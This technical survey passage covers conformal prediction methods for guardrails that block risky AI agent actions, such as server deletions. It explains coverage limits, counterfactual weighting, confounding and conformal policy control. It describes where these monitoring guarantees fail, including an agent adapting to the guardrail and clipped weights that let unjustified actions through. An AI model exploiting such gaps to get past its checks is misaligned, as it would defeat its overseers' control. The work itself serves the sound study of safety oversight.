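Once the company has set its threshold, the coverage for new cases is a fixed but unknown number. If the cases are independent and the scores have no ties, this number follows a beta distribution over possible calibration sets, with parameters k and n + 1 − k, where n is the number of calibration cases and k is the rank of the score used as the threshold. For 1,000 calibration cases and a 90% target, k is 901. Mean coverage is then 90.0%, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points, so about 95% of calibration sets give coverage between 88% and 92%.

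*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) gives the same law in a form that helps guard against an unlucky set of records. The probability that the real error rate exceeds E is the probability of at most n − k successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability E. If the company uses the 90th smallest of its 99 scores as the threshold, the real error rate has a 46% chance of exceeding 10%. Using the 95th smallest score instead lowers this chance to 2.5%. With 1,000 records, moving from the 901st score to the 916th is enough to bring it just below 5%.

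### Routine and unusual actions

Suppose 98% of the proposed deletions are routine and 2% are unusual. The world model's errors in predicting repair time are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 hour for routine deletions and 3.35 hours for unusual ones. The company uses the absolute error as its score and asks for 95% coverage. With plenty of data, the threshold settles at about 2.05 hours. An interval of 2.05 hours either side of the prediction covers 96% of the routine cases but only 46% of the unusual ones, and the average is exactly on target:

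0.98 × 0.96 + 0.02 × 0.46 = 0.95.

In 10,000 deletions, the intervals miss 392 of the 9,800 routine repair times and 108 of the 200 unusual ones. More calibration data would only make the estimate of the 2.05-hour threshold more precise.

Uneven coverage matters even more when someone selects the cases. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, mention drug discovery, where prediction sets can have the right average coverage and still understate the uncertainty about the most promising compounds, which are the ones a laboratory would pursue. Similarly, an agent that searches for actions with low predicted harm could choose mostly actions for which the predicted harm is too low.

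Colombo derives limits on how many cases can have poor coverage. If the average error rate is α, Markov's inequality implies that the error rate can exceed α/δ in at most a fraction δ of cases. With a 5% average, at most one case in ten can have an error rate above 50%, but 5% of cases could still have no coverage at all.

A sharper bound uses V, the variance of coverage across situations. In at least a fraction 1 − δ of cases, coverage is no lower than

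1 − α − √(V(1 − δ)/δ).

In the server example, V is 0.0049, and δ = 2% gives a floor of exactly 46%. For δ = 0.5%, the floor is below zero, so the bound is useless for very rare situations. On four public datasets with a 95% target, Colombo estimated V at between 0.007 and 0.015. But these estimates average over only about log n neighbouring cases, and with eight neighbours, chance alone would produce a variance of about 0.006 even if coverage were 95% everywhere.

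### Why no method can cover every situation

The ideal is conditional coverage, meaning 95% coverage in every situation x. Vovk proved in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, that no useful method can guarantee this for every possible distribution of the data when situations vary continuously and each exact situation therefore has zero probability.

For a numerical outcome such as repair time, a method with this guarantee must, in almost every situation, output an infinitely long set at least 95% of the time. For a yes-or-no outcome, each answer must be in the set at least 95% of the time. A guardrail that allows a deletion only when the set excludes "harm" would therefore block at least 95% of deletions, however safe they were.

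The proof starts with any distribution, any situation x, and a neighbourhood of x so small that a new case falls in it with probability one in ten million. It then alters the distribution inside the neighbourhood so that every deletion there does harm. With 1,000 records, the chance that any of them comes from the neighbourhood is about one in 10,000, so the records are almost always the same under both distributions. Under the altered distribution, the method must include "harm" at x at least 95% of the time, so under the original one it must do so at least 94.99% of the time. A smaller neighbourhood brings this figure as close to 95% as desired. The same argument works for any other outcome, such as a repair time of a million hours.

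*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) derives the theorem from classical results about hypothesis tests, so the limit is not specific to conformal methods. The theorem does not apply to a situation that recurs exactly. For example, a company that runs the same deletion command on the same kind of temporary folder every night can calibrate on those nights alone. But if the description of each deletion includes the folder's size and age to enough decimal places, no two deletions are the same and the theorem applies.

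Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, considered the weaker requirement of 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the cases. A method can meet this trivially by missing only 0.5% of all cases, because even if every miss falls in one such subgroup, that subgroup's error rate is at most 5%. They proved that no method can meet the requirement with substantially shorter intervals on average. For subgroups as small as 2% of cases, the company would need 99.9% coverage overall, and therefore at least 999 calibration cases. In the server example, every interval would grow from 2.05 to about 6.6 hours on either side, including those for the routine deletions that were fine before.

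### The same limit for harm probabilities

Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, showed that a similar limit applies when we put an interval around the probability that an action will do harm, instead of predicting whether it will. The interval must contain the true probability in 95% of cases on average, for every distribution. This is weaker than the earlier requirement, which had to hold in every situation. Barber proved that if no single situation has positive probability, any such interval must also contain the actual outcome, 0 or 1, at least 95% of the time.

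The reason is that two different worlds can produce records that look the same if no situation ever repeats. In the first, every deletion does harm with probability 1%. In the second, 1% of possible deletions are certain to do harm and the rest are certain not to, with the harmful ones scattered without any pattern. Each deletion's harm probability in the second world is therefore 0 or 1, and a valid interval has to contain that value 95% of the time. Since the records don't distinguish the two worlds, the method has to produce equally wide intervals in the first.

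Barber calculated how wide. When every action has the same harm probability, the average length of a 95% interval is at least:

| True harm probability of every action | Minimum average length |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 |
| 5% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.95 |

These minimums do not depend on the number of records. They apply to harm bounds because an upper bound on a probability is an interval that starts at zero. Higher confidence raises the minimums. At 99% confidence, the minimum for a true probability of 1% is 0.5.

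Barber also constructed randomised intervals that approach the minimum. For a harm probability of 1%, the interval runs from 0 to an upper end drawn at random between 0 and 20%. If a guardrail required the upper end to be at most 5%, it would allow only a quarter of the deletions, even though each has a harm probability of 1%.

The limit concerns the probability for an individual action. The company can still estimate the overall harm rate quite accurately from 1,000 records, and distribution-free methods exist for calibrating forecasts. A forecast of 1% for every deletion is calibrated in both of the worlds above, even though it is wrong about every deletion in the second.

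### Calibrating each group separately

If a company can name in advance the groups it cares about, it can calibrate separately on each group's records. Vovk developed this method for any fixed division of cases into categories. It compares the new case's score only with scores from the same category, so the rank argument holds within each category. In his example, a predictor with a 5% overall error rate errs for 10% of men and no women, which could leave both groups dissatisfied with the stated rate.

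In the server example, separate calibration gives routine deletions an interval of 1.96 hours either side of the prediction and unusual ones 6.6 hours, so coverage is 95% for both. This takes more data, because each group needs at least 19 cases for a finite 95% threshold. With 1,000 records, the company has only about 20 unusual deletions. With 99 records it has about two, so the interval for unusual deletions is infinite. A hierarchical Bayesian model, which shares information between groups, can improve the predictions for a small group and so narrow its intervals, but the group still needs at least 19 cases for its own guarantee.

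The category can also be the outcome, which Vovk calls label-conditional prediction. Unlike marginal coverage, it rules out a method that always predicts "no harm", because the set must include "harm" for at least 95% of the deletions that turn out to be harmful. A guardrail that blocks an action whenever "harm" is in the set would then miss at most 5% of harmful actions. This requires at least 19 recorded cases of harm, which may be too many to accept when the accidents are serious. It also does not limit how many harmless actions the guardrail blocks.

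### Coverage over a class of shifts

Groups often overlap. A deletion can be unusual, involve a large folder and happen at night, and a separate calibration for each combination soon runs out of data. The method of Gibbs and colleagues handles overlapping groups with a single fit. It starts from the fact that coverage is 1 − α in every situation exactly when

E[f(X) × (1{Y in the set} − (1 − α))] = 0

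for every function f. Here 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The impossibility theorem rules out a guarantee for every f, so they require it only for a chosen class of functions. A class that contains only constants gives ordinary marginal coverage. A function that equals 1 inside a group and 0 outside gives coverage for the group. More generally, a non-negative f describes a shift in which situations become more common in proportion to f(x), while the outcomes in each situation stay as likely as before.

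The threshold is now a function g(x) from the same class. The company might choose

g(x) = b₀ + b₁ × (1 if unusual) + b₂ × (1 if large),

so that the allowance for error depends on the kind of deletion. To decide whether a candidate outcome belongs in the set, the method adds the new case with that outcome to the calibration cases and fits g to all n + 1 scores. The fit minimises the pinball loss. At a 95% target, a score one hour above g costs 0.95 and a score one hour below costs 0.05, so the best fit has about 5% of the scores above it. The candidate stays in the set if its own score is no higher than g at the new case.

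At the best fit, no small change to g within the class can lower the loss. This means that, setting aside scores exactly on g, the misses weighted by any f in the class make up exactly 5% of the total weight. The fit treats the new case like all the others, so by exchangeability the same balance holds for the new case. In the example, the company is guaranteed at least 95% coverage for deletions overall, for unusual deletions and for large ones. It has no such guarantee for deletions that are both unusual and large unless it adds them as another group.

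However, coverage for a group with probability p can exceed the target by up to the number of groups divided by (n + 1)p. With three groups, n = 1,000 records and p = 2%, that is 15 percentage points, so the guarantee allows anything from 95% to 100%. Including the new case in the fit still helps. In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, ordinary quantile regression, which leaves the new case out, covered noticeably too little when the class had one parameter for every 10 or 20 calibration cases.

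A richer class gives protection closer to the ideal, but a class with n + 1 or more free parameters can fit every score exactly, and then the prediction set includes every possible outcome. Gibbs and colleagues deal with this by penalising complicated functions. Coverage under a given shift may then miss the target, but users can estimate by how much. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that users still have to know which shifts to expect, and that the sets may become too large to be useful. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to weights that depend on the outcome as well as the situation.

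### Limiting how unevenly the errors fall

Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, limit the L^k norm of the error rate in the neighbourhood of a randomly chosen situation. This norm is the k-th root of the average of the error rate's k-th power, and the method does not need a list of groups. For k = 1, the norm is essentially the ordinary average. Larger values of k give more weight to high error rates, and the limit as k goes to infinity would require a low error rate in every neighbourhood.

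With a limit of α, at most a fraction (α/ε)^k of neighbourhoods can have an error rate of ε or more. For α = 10%, up to half of the neighbourhoods could have an error rate of 20% or more if k = 1, a quarter if k = 2, and an eighth if k = 3.

For k = 2, the method uses pairs of calibration cases. The chance that two independent cases from the same neighbourhood are both misses is the square of the error rate there. So the method draws a random neighbourhood for each pair, counts how often both cases fall in it and both are misses, and raises the threshold until the share of double misses is at most α². This would not work for exact situations, because each occurs only once, leaving no pairs to compare.

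Lee and Ren use one threshold for all cases, so improving coverage for unusual actions also widens the intervals for routine ones. The table compares the approaches in the server example, assuming that data is plentiful and that no neighbourhood mixes the two kinds of deletion.

| Method | Routine: half-width and coverage | Unusual: half-width and coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 95% on average | 2.05 hours, 96% | 2.05 hours, 46% |
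| L² limit of 5% | 3.1 hours, 99.8% | 3.1 hours, 65% |
| 99.9% on average | 6.6 hours, almost 100% | 6.6 hours, 95% |
| Separate calibration, or Gibbs and colleagues with a group for each kind | 1.96 hours, 95% | 6.6 hours, 95% |

The methods that know about the two kinds of deletion do best, but someone had to tell them.

### A guarantee for each action chosen

For a guardrail, the most important group is the set of actions it allows, since a low rate of harm among all proposals is compatible with a much higher rate among those that run. Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, aim at this problem. Their decision maker sees a situation X, chooses an action a(X) and receives a utility u that depends on the action and the unknown outcome Y. It also states a floor ν(X) for the utility. The constraint is

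P(u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X) | a(X) = a) ≥ 1 − α for every action a.

For example, among the cases in which a doctor chooses surgery, at most a fraction α may turn out worse than the stated floor. Good results from other treatments cannot make up for a higher rate for surgery.

The decision maker considers the worst outcome in the prediction set for each action and picks the action whose worst outcome is best. This creates a circle, because the groups depend on the actions, the actions depend on the prediction sets, and the sets depend on how the method calibrates the groups. The algorithm, AC-RAC, deals with this by giving each action its own parameter. A higher value leads to larger sets for the cases that receive the action. For each possible outcome of the new case, AC-RAC does the following:

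1. Add the new case with that outcome to the calibration cases, and set all parameters to zero.
2. Compute every case's prediction set and the action that follows from it.
3. For each action, find the share of its cases whose outcome is in the set. Raise the action's parameter if the share is below 1 − α, and lower it if the share is above.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds.
5. Keep the outcome if it is in the new case's set under the final parameters.

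Zhu and colleagues tested AC-RAC on chest X-rays from the COVID-19 Radiography Database. A neural network estimated the probabilities of four labels: normal, pneumonia, COVID-19 and lung opacity. The possible actions were no action, antibiotics, quarantine and additional testing. Each action had a utility from 0 to 10 for each label, taken from a table that ChatGPT had generated for an earlier paper. They mainly compared AC-RAC with RAC, an earlier method by Kiyani and colleagues that guarantees safety only on average. A critical error meant choosing an action with a very bad outcome for the patient.

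| Result at a 95% target | AC-RAC | RAC |
|---|---|---|
| Critical errors | 0.35% | 3.99% |
| Average number of labels in the set, out of four | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| Patients given no action | 4.87% | 30.94% |
| Patients given antibiotics | 1.11% | 0.68% |
| Patients sent to quarantine | 2.72% | 0% |
| Patients sent for additional testing | 91.31% | 68.38% |

Critical errors fell by a factor of eleven. AC-RAC sent nine in ten patients for more tests, which suggests that it is much more cautious than RAC, although Zhu and colleagues argue that it is not, because its sets are only 3.7% larger. The average set contained more than three of the four labels, so the network's predictions gave little basis for choosing any other action.

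In a second test, on MovieLens ratings, the system decided whether to recommend a film. The utility of a recommendation was the user's rating minus three. AC-RAC kept its error rates at or below the target for both decisions, and its average utility stayed within 5% of RAC's.

The guarantee is less secure than the theorem implies. In a stress test on the X-rays, AC-RAC's coverage for a rare action was 92.7%, better than RAC's 87.1% but below the 95% target. The proof also has a gap. The theorem is about the action the decision maker takes, which depends on the final prediction set. But the proof uses the action that follows from the parameters fitted with the true outcome, which the decision maker doesn't know. The two actions could differ because the final set combines the results of several fits.

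AC-RAC also requires a finite set of actions, because each action needs its own parameter. Zhu and colleagues tested up to ten actions, and critical errors stayed between 0.21% and 0.35%. They suggest dividing a continuous range of actions into a finite number, which keeps the guarantee for the divided version. An agent that writes its own commands has far too many possible actions for this, but a guardrail has only two, allow and block. A guarantee for "allow" would be much closer to a limit on executed harm than marginal coverage is, though it would still be an average over everything the guardrail allows, both routine and unusual.

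### What a Bayesian model adds

The impossibility theorems apply to methods that assume nothing about the distribution. A Bayesian model does make assumptions, which can support conclusions about a particular situation. Tibshirani and colleagues illustrate this with ordinary linear regression. If the outcome is a linear function of the inputs plus normal noise of constant variance, the textbook prediction interval has exactly the stated coverage at every x. A Bayesian with the standard noninformative prior gets the same interval.

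The interval widens for unfamiliar cases. Suppose the company predicts repair time from folder size using 100 records. For a folder five standard deviations larger than average, the interval is about 12% wider than for an average folder. But the company may have no records of folders that large. Both the prediction and the extra width depend on the same straight line continuing that far. If repair times rise steeply for very large folders, the interval will be wrong for them.

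Barber's paper also indicates how much the error in an estimated harm probability depends on the assumptions. If a logistic model with d inputs is correct, the typical error shrinks like √(d/n), where n is the number of records. With 10 inputs and 10,000 records, this is about 0.03, ignoring constants. If the only assumption is that the probability does not change too quickly between similar situations, the error shrinks like n^(−1/(2 + d)), which is about 0.46 for the same d and n.

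A conformal wrapper can use a Bayesian model without relying on it for average coverage. Zhu and colleagues suggest starting from Bayesian posteriors and then calibrating the prediction sets. If the data follow the model, conformal methods can be competitive with model-based ones, according to *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025).

In the server example, the company could divide each error by the model's predicted standard deviation for that deletion and use the result as the score. If the model correctly predicts 1 hour for routine deletions and 3.35 hours for unusual ones, a single threshold of 1.96 gives 95% coverage for both. If both predictions are half what they should be, calibration doubles the threshold and coverage is again 95% for both. But if the model predicts 1 hour for every deletion, the intervals are the same as before, and coverage for unusual deletions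 is only 46%. Calibration on the pooled records can correct an error in scale that all situations share, but it relies on the model to predict correctly which situations are more uncertain than others.

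## Predicting the harm of actions never taken, 2019 to 2026

Calibration requires records of what past actions did, and a company has these only for actions it took. When a guardrail blocks a deletion, nobody finds out how long the repairs would have taken. The records therefore describe actions that somebody considered safe enough to run, while the guardrail has to judge every action the agent proposes.

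Suppose 80% of an agent's proposals are to delete log folders and 20% are to delete databases. Until now, staff have reviewed each proposal, allowing 80% of the log deletions and 20% of the database deletions. Database deletions therefore make up only about 6% of the records. The world model's errors in predicting repair time are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 hour for logs and 3 hours for databases.

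With plenty of records and a 90% target, split conformal prediction gives a threshold of 1.80 hours for the absolute error. This threshold covers 90% of deletions like those the staff allowed, 83% of all proposals, and 69% of the deletions that staff blocked, half of which target databases. More records of the same kind would not change these figures.

### Weighting the records

In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) showed how to correct for such a mismatch. They assume that only the mix of situations differs between the records and the new cases, and that each outcome is as likely as before in any given situation. Drift over time, or an agent that adapts to the guardrail, can break this assumption.

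Weighted conformal prediction gives each situation x a weight w(x), which is its density among new cases divided by its density among calibration cases. In the example, the weight is 80%/94.1% = 0.85 for logs and 20%/5.9% = 3.4 for databases.

1. Compute the nonconformity score and the weight of each calibration case.
2. Compute the weight of the new case from its situation.
3. Divide every weight by the total, including the new case's weight, so that the resulting shares sum to one.
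4. Treat the new case's score as infinite, because its outcome is unknown.
5. Go through the scores from lowest to highest and add up their shares. The threshold is the score at which the running total reaches 1 − α.

If all the weights are equal, every share is 1/(n + 1) and the result is the same as in ordinary split conformal prediction. Multiplying all the weights by a positive constant does not change the shares.

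To see why this works, suppose we know all n + 1 cases and their true outcomes, but not which case is new. Under exchangeability, each case is equally likely to be the new one. Here, a database case is four times as likely as a log case, because its weight is four times as large. In general, the probability that a case is the new one equals its share of the total weight, so the new score is no higher than the weighted threshold with probability at least 1 − α.

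In the example, weighting raises the threshold from 1.80 to 2.37 hours, which restores 90% coverage over all proposals. This is still marginal coverage, with about 98% for logs and 57% for databases.

Weighting also makes the threshold less precise, because a few heavily weighted records strongly influence it. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of records is (Σw)²/Σw². By this formula, 1,000 records in the example are equivalent to about 735 unweighted ones.

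Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. In each of 5,000 trials, they fitted a linear regression to a quarter of the data and calibrated on another quarter. They drew a test set from the remaining half, favouring certain values of two of the five inputs. At a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the shifted cases, and the weighted version covered 90.8%. When they estimated the weights by training a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from test inputs, coverage was 91.0%.

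### When one action outweighs the records

Suppose the company has 20 relevant records with weight 1 each, and the agent proposes an action with weight 5. The records make up 80% of the total weight of 25, and the proposed action's unknown score makes up the other 20%. The running total over the records stops at 80%, short of the required 90%, so the threshold is infinite and the 90% prediction set contains every possible loss.

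An 80% set would be finite, but its threshold would be the largest recorded score. In general, the threshold is finite only if the records' total weight is at least (1 − α)/α times the weight of the new case. For an action of weight 5, a 90% target needs at least 45 records of weight 1, and a 99% target needs at least 495.

### Weights from the probability that an action runs

Lei and Candès (2020) applied weighted conformal prediction to medicine and policy in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*. Each person either receives a treatment or doesn't, so one of the two possible outcomes, called the counterfactual, is never observed. The same problem arises for a guardrail if we treat "the command runs" as the treatment.

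The weights come from the propensity score e(x), the probability that a case in situation x receives the treatment. In the server example, this probability is 0.8 for logs and 0.2 for databases. The right weight depends on which actions the company wants to cover.

| Actions to cover | Weight | Logs | Databases | 90% threshold | Coverage without weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those that staff would allow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.80 hours | 90% |
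| All proposals | 1/e | 1.25 | 5 | 2.37 hours | 83% |
| Those that staff would block | (1 − e)/e | 0.25 | 4 | 3.85 hours | 69% |

These weights are correct if strong ignorability holds. This assumption requires that, among cases with the same recorded situation, whether the action was taken carries no information about the harm it would cause.

In a randomised experiment, the assumption holds by design and the researchers know e(x) because they chose it. Lei and Candès prove that if everyone also complies with the assigned treatment, coverage is at least 1 − α for any sample size, even if the outcome model is completely wrong.

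A guardrail could create such an experiment by randomly allowing a small share of the actions it would otherwise block. For example, it might allow every log deletion and a random 5% of database deletions. In calibration for the blocked deletions, log records then have zero weight and all database records have equal weight. A finite 90% threshold requires records from nine database deletions that the guardrail would normally block as too dangerous, which takes about 180 database proposals. A 99% threshold requires 99 such records, or about 1,980 proposals.

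### When the probabilities are estimates

Usually nobody has randomised anything, so the company has to estimate e(x) from its logs. Coverage is then at least 1 − α − Δ, where Δ is half the average absolute error in the weights over the calibration distribution. Suppose the company thinks that staff allowed 40% of database deletions when they really allowed 20%. With weights scaled to average one, Δ is about 0.09, so the guarantee for all proposals falls from 90% to 81%. The threshold would be 1.97 hours, and the actual coverage would be 86%.

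An accurate outcome model can compensate for bad weights. Lei and Candès use a score that measures how far an outcome falls outside the model's predicted range, with negative values for outcomes inside it. If the model's 90% ranges are right in every situation, 90% of the scores in each situation are at or below zero, so the threshold is about zero however the records are weighted. They prove that, under some technical conditions, coverage approaches the target as data accumulate if either the propensity score or the model's ranges become accurate. This property is called double robustness. The company could use a Bayesian world model to supply the ranges.

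Their experiments included Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), which predicts outcomes by summing many small decision trees. In the first experiment, the outcome without treatment was always zero, much as a blocked deletion requires no repairs. The outcome with treatment depended on two inputs out of either 10 or 100. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 cases for each of eight settings. Each case had a 25% to 50% probability of treatment, and an average of about 417 cases per dataset had an observed outcome under treatment.

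At a 95% target, BART's own prediction intervals had the right coverage when the noise level was constant. When the noise level varied with the inputs, coverage fell short, especially if the inputs were correlated. The conformal intervals built on BART had almost exactly the right coverage in all eight settings. When the noise level was constant, they were nearly as short as the ideal intervals, which were 3.92 long.

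Lei and Candès then analyzed data based on the National Study of Learning Mindsets, a large trial of a psychological intervention for students. They found some evidence that individual students benefited, but only at error rates above 25%, which illustrates how wide valid intervals for one person can be. Predicting the effect on a student is harder than the guardrail's problem, because the effect is a difference between two uncertain outcomes.

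### Positivity and wholly new actions

All these methods need positivity, the condition that every action of interest was tried with some probability in every relevant situation. *Conformal Off-policy Prediction* (2022) requires this probability, e(x), to stay above a fixed positive number. As e(x) approaches zero, the weight 1/e(x) grows without limit. At zero, the interval for the outcome runs from minus to plus infinity. Lei and Candès note that the coverage guarantee still holds, but only because such an interval excludes nothing.

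An ordinary guardrail violates positivity by design. If it blocks every action whose estimated harm exceeds a limit, those actions have zero probability of running. Strong ignorability holds because the decision depends only on recorded information, but the blocked actions have no outcomes to weight. Human reviewers are less consistent, so they may have allowed some actions of nearly every kind, but their decisions may depend on unrecorded information.

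No method can provide an informative guarantee for a wholly new kind of action without further assumptions. Suppose the agent proposes to replace the company's encryption keys, which nobody has done before. As in the impossibility proofs for conditional coverage, the records would be the same whether this is always harmless or always harmful. A method with 90% coverage for such actions in both cases must therefore include both "harm" and "no harm" in its prediction at least 80% of the time.

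A world model can distinguish the two worlds if it encodes how encryption keys work, but the records provide no test of whether it does so correctly. The company could make positivity appear to hold by describing the action more vaguely, for instance as "an administrative command". It would then have to assume that the outcomes of past administrative commands are representative of the outcomes of replacing the keys, and nothing in the records supports that assumption.

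Numerical fixes in software can also hide the problem. In the wing-section experiment, one of the classifiers gave a probability of exactly 1 that an input came from the test set in about 2% of cases, which implies an infinite weight. Tibshirani and colleagues limited the estimates to between 0.01 and 0.99 to avoid numerical trouble. In a guardrail, the same fix could turn an infinite threshold, which would block the action, into a finite one that the data do not justify.

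### When the reviewers know more than the records

Suppose staff look inside each folder before deciding whether to allow its deletion, but record only its size and age. Among folders of the same size and age, they allow the safer deletions. The records then understate the harm that the blocked deletions would have done, even if the company knows e(x) exactly. Statisticians call the unrecorded contents a hidden confounder.

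Jin, Ren and Candès (2021), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects*, and Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Conformal Sensitivity Analysis for Individual Treatment Effects*, independently developed conformal methods for this problem. Both methods use a number Γ to limit the strength of the confounding. They assume that knowing the hidden factor would multiply or divide the odds of treatment given the recorded situation alone by at most Γ. If Γ = 1, there is no hidden confounding.

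This limit doesn't determine the weight of a record, but it confines it to a range. For an interval that should cover all proposals, the weight is between

1 + (1 − e)/(Γe) and 1 + Γ(1 − e)/e,

apart from a constant factor. The method then assumes the worst combination. It gives the lowest permitted weight to records with scores up to the threshold, and the highest to the new case and to records with scores above it. The threshold is the smallest score at which the lower group still holds 1 − α of the total weight. If the true confounding is no stronger than Γ and the propensity score is right, coverage is at least 1 − α. The outcome distributions that Γ permits form a credal set, and the guarantee holds for every member.

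The table shows how far the threshold moves if there are many records and half of the proposals in each recorded situation run. Without confounding, a 90% target would put the threshold at the 90th percentile of the recorded scores.

| Γ | Percentile needed to cover all proposals | Percentile needed to cover blocked proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| 2 | 94.7 | 97.3 |
| 5 | 97.8 | 99.6 |

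Jin and colleagues simulated a confounder that distorted the records in nearly the worst possible way, with Γ between 1 and 5. Their intervals reached the target coverage in every setting, while intervals that ignored the confounding fell short. In real data on students' academic performance after a mindset intervention, 7.2% of the students showed, at 90% confidence, a benefit that confounding of strength Γ = 2 could not explain.

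The true Γ cannot be estimated from the data, so someone has to choose it. Yin and colleagues suggest leaving out each recorded feature in turn and measuring how much the estimated odds of treatment change. If leaving out the folder's age changes the odds by a factor of 1.5, then Γ = 1.5 allows for a hidden factor about as important as age. This comparison is only a rough guide, because a reviewer who looks inside the folder may learn far more about it than its age indicates.

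### Predicting outcomes under a new policy

A company may also want to predict what would happen if it replaced its whole policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* (Taufiq, Ton and colleagues, 2022) predicts outcomes under a new policy from records made under an old one.

Their weight depends on the outcome y as well as the situation x:

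w(x, y) = P(y | x, new policy) / P(y | x, old policy).

If ten-hour repairs in some situation are three times as likely under the new policy as under the old one, records of ten-hour repairs in that situation get three times the weight. Computing this ratio requires a world model, which predicts what follows from each action. The method also needs enough overlap between the two policies and no hidden confounding.

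One alternative is to use the world model's predictions directly. Taufiq and colleagues compared this with weighted conformal prediction in a simulation with four possible actions, 5,000 calibration cases and a 90% target. When the policy changed most, the weighted conformal intervals had 91% coverage, compared with 87% for intervals sampled from the model and 85% for conformal intervals that ignored the change. Another method that reweights past outcomes reached 94%, but its intervals were more than four times as long as the weighted conformal ones. On a dataset of website recommendations, the model's own prediction sets had coverage above the target, between 96% and 99%, while the weighted conformal sets stayed between 89% and 91%.

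In these tests, using the world model to compute the weights was safer than relying on its predictions. But the guarantee still depends on the weights, so it can fail if the world model is wrong enough. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible sets of records. *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2025) instead constructs intervals that aim for the stated coverage, with high probability, given the particular records at hand.

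### Limiting the departure from a safe policy

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, turn the problem around. Instead of predicting the harm of a given new policy, they use the records of a safe policy to decide how far a new one may depart from it. The safe policy π₀ must have an expected loss no higher than the user's limit α. The new policy π₁ is one that somebody has trained for better performance, perhaps with little regard for safety. The method combines them into a policy that takes action a in situation x with probability proportional to

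min(π₁(a | x), β × π₀(a | x)).

As β increases from very small to very large values, the combined policy changes from the safe policy to the new one. The method tries increasing values of β and, at each one, reweights the safe policy's records to estimate the combined policy's expected loss. The estimate includes one extra case with the largest possible weight and the worst possible loss, to allow for the unknown outcome of the next action. The search stops when the estimate exceeds α, and the agent uses the previous value of β.

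A simple server example has three actions. Archiving a folder never does harm, deleting temporary files does harm in 2% of cases, and deleting a database does harm in 30%. The table assumes 1,000 records from the safe policy in which the actions and harms occur at exactly their expected rates.

| Policy | Archive | Delete temporary files | Delete database | True harm rate | Estimate with the extra case |
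|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe policy | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| β = 2 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 2.4% | 2.9% |
| β = 7 | 26% | 65% | 9% | 4.0% | 4.9% |
| β = 10 | 25% | 62.5% | 12.5% | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| New policy | 20% | 50% | 30% | 10.0% | 12.6% |

With a limit of 5%, the search stops at a β of about 7.2. To carry out the policy for β = 7, the agent can draw actions from the new policy and pass them through a random filter. The filter accepts every archiving and every deletion of temporary files, but only 23% of database deletions. If the filter rejects an action, the agent draws again.

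This approach avoids the positivity problem by restricting the agent. If the safe policy never takes an action, neither does the combined policy. At β = 7, no action can become more than about nine times as frequent as under the safe policy, so very rare actions stay rare even if the records contain no example of them. The company could still loosen its guardrail in stages, because each new calibration can include records from earlier combined policies.

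The theorem limits the expected loss to

α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how sensitive β is to a single record. This second term can be large. In the example, about ten of the 1,000 records are database deletions, and three of these did harm. If one of those three had turned out harmless instead, the stopping point would move from 7.2 to about 10.2, a relative change of 41%. With ε = 0.41, the theorem guarantees only a harm rate below 44%. With 10,000 records, a similar calculation gives a change of about 4% and a guarantee of about 9%.

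The search can also go wrong if the records are unlucky. If only one of the ten database deletions had done harm, the search would have continued to a β of about 17, where the true harm rate is 7%. When each deletion has a 30% chance of harm, this happens about one time in eight.

The theorem also requires exact weights, but computing them means summing over all orderings of the records, which takes too much computation. Prinster and colleagues instead approximate the past policies by a single mixture and estimate the largest weight from samples. They also assume that the mix of situations stays stable and that the agent can compute the probabilities its policies assign to actions. They describe the guarantee as marginal, so it is more useful for deciding whether to deploy a policy than for judging a single action.

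They tested the method on two kinds of task. In the first, a learner chose which data points to label next in three regression datasets, and some points were forbidden. The method kept violations at the 20% limit while the learner's predictions improved. In some cases the predictions became more accurate than without the limit, apparently because the learner wasted less effort on forbidden points.

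In the other task, a small language model proposed sequences for a synthetic problem that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals soon violated the constraints. The method reduced this rate according to the chosen limit, and limits above 60% led to slightly better designs. These results show that the mechanism works in practice despite the approximations. However, limits of 20% or 60% are far too loose for a guardrail against serious harm, and violations in these tests harmed nobody.

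### Filling the gap with simulated outcomes

A world model can simulate an outcome for any action, including those the guardrail blocked, so the company could add these simulated outcomes to the calibration set. *Synthetic Counterfactual Labels for Efficient Conformal Counterfactual Inference* (2025) builds on this idea by using a pre-trained model, possibly a language model, to generate the outcomes that untreated people would have had under treatment. The method makes no assumption about the model's quality, and the generated outcomes only approximate the true ones, which makes coverage harder to guarantee.

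If all the calibration outcomes come from the world model, the prediction sets are guaranteed to contain 90% of the outcomes the model would generate, but not necessarily 90% of those on the real servers. For example, the earlier world model assumed a standard deviation of 1 hour for repair times when the true figure was 2 hours. Calibrating on its simulated repairs only reproduces its own 90% interval, which covers 59% of real repairs.

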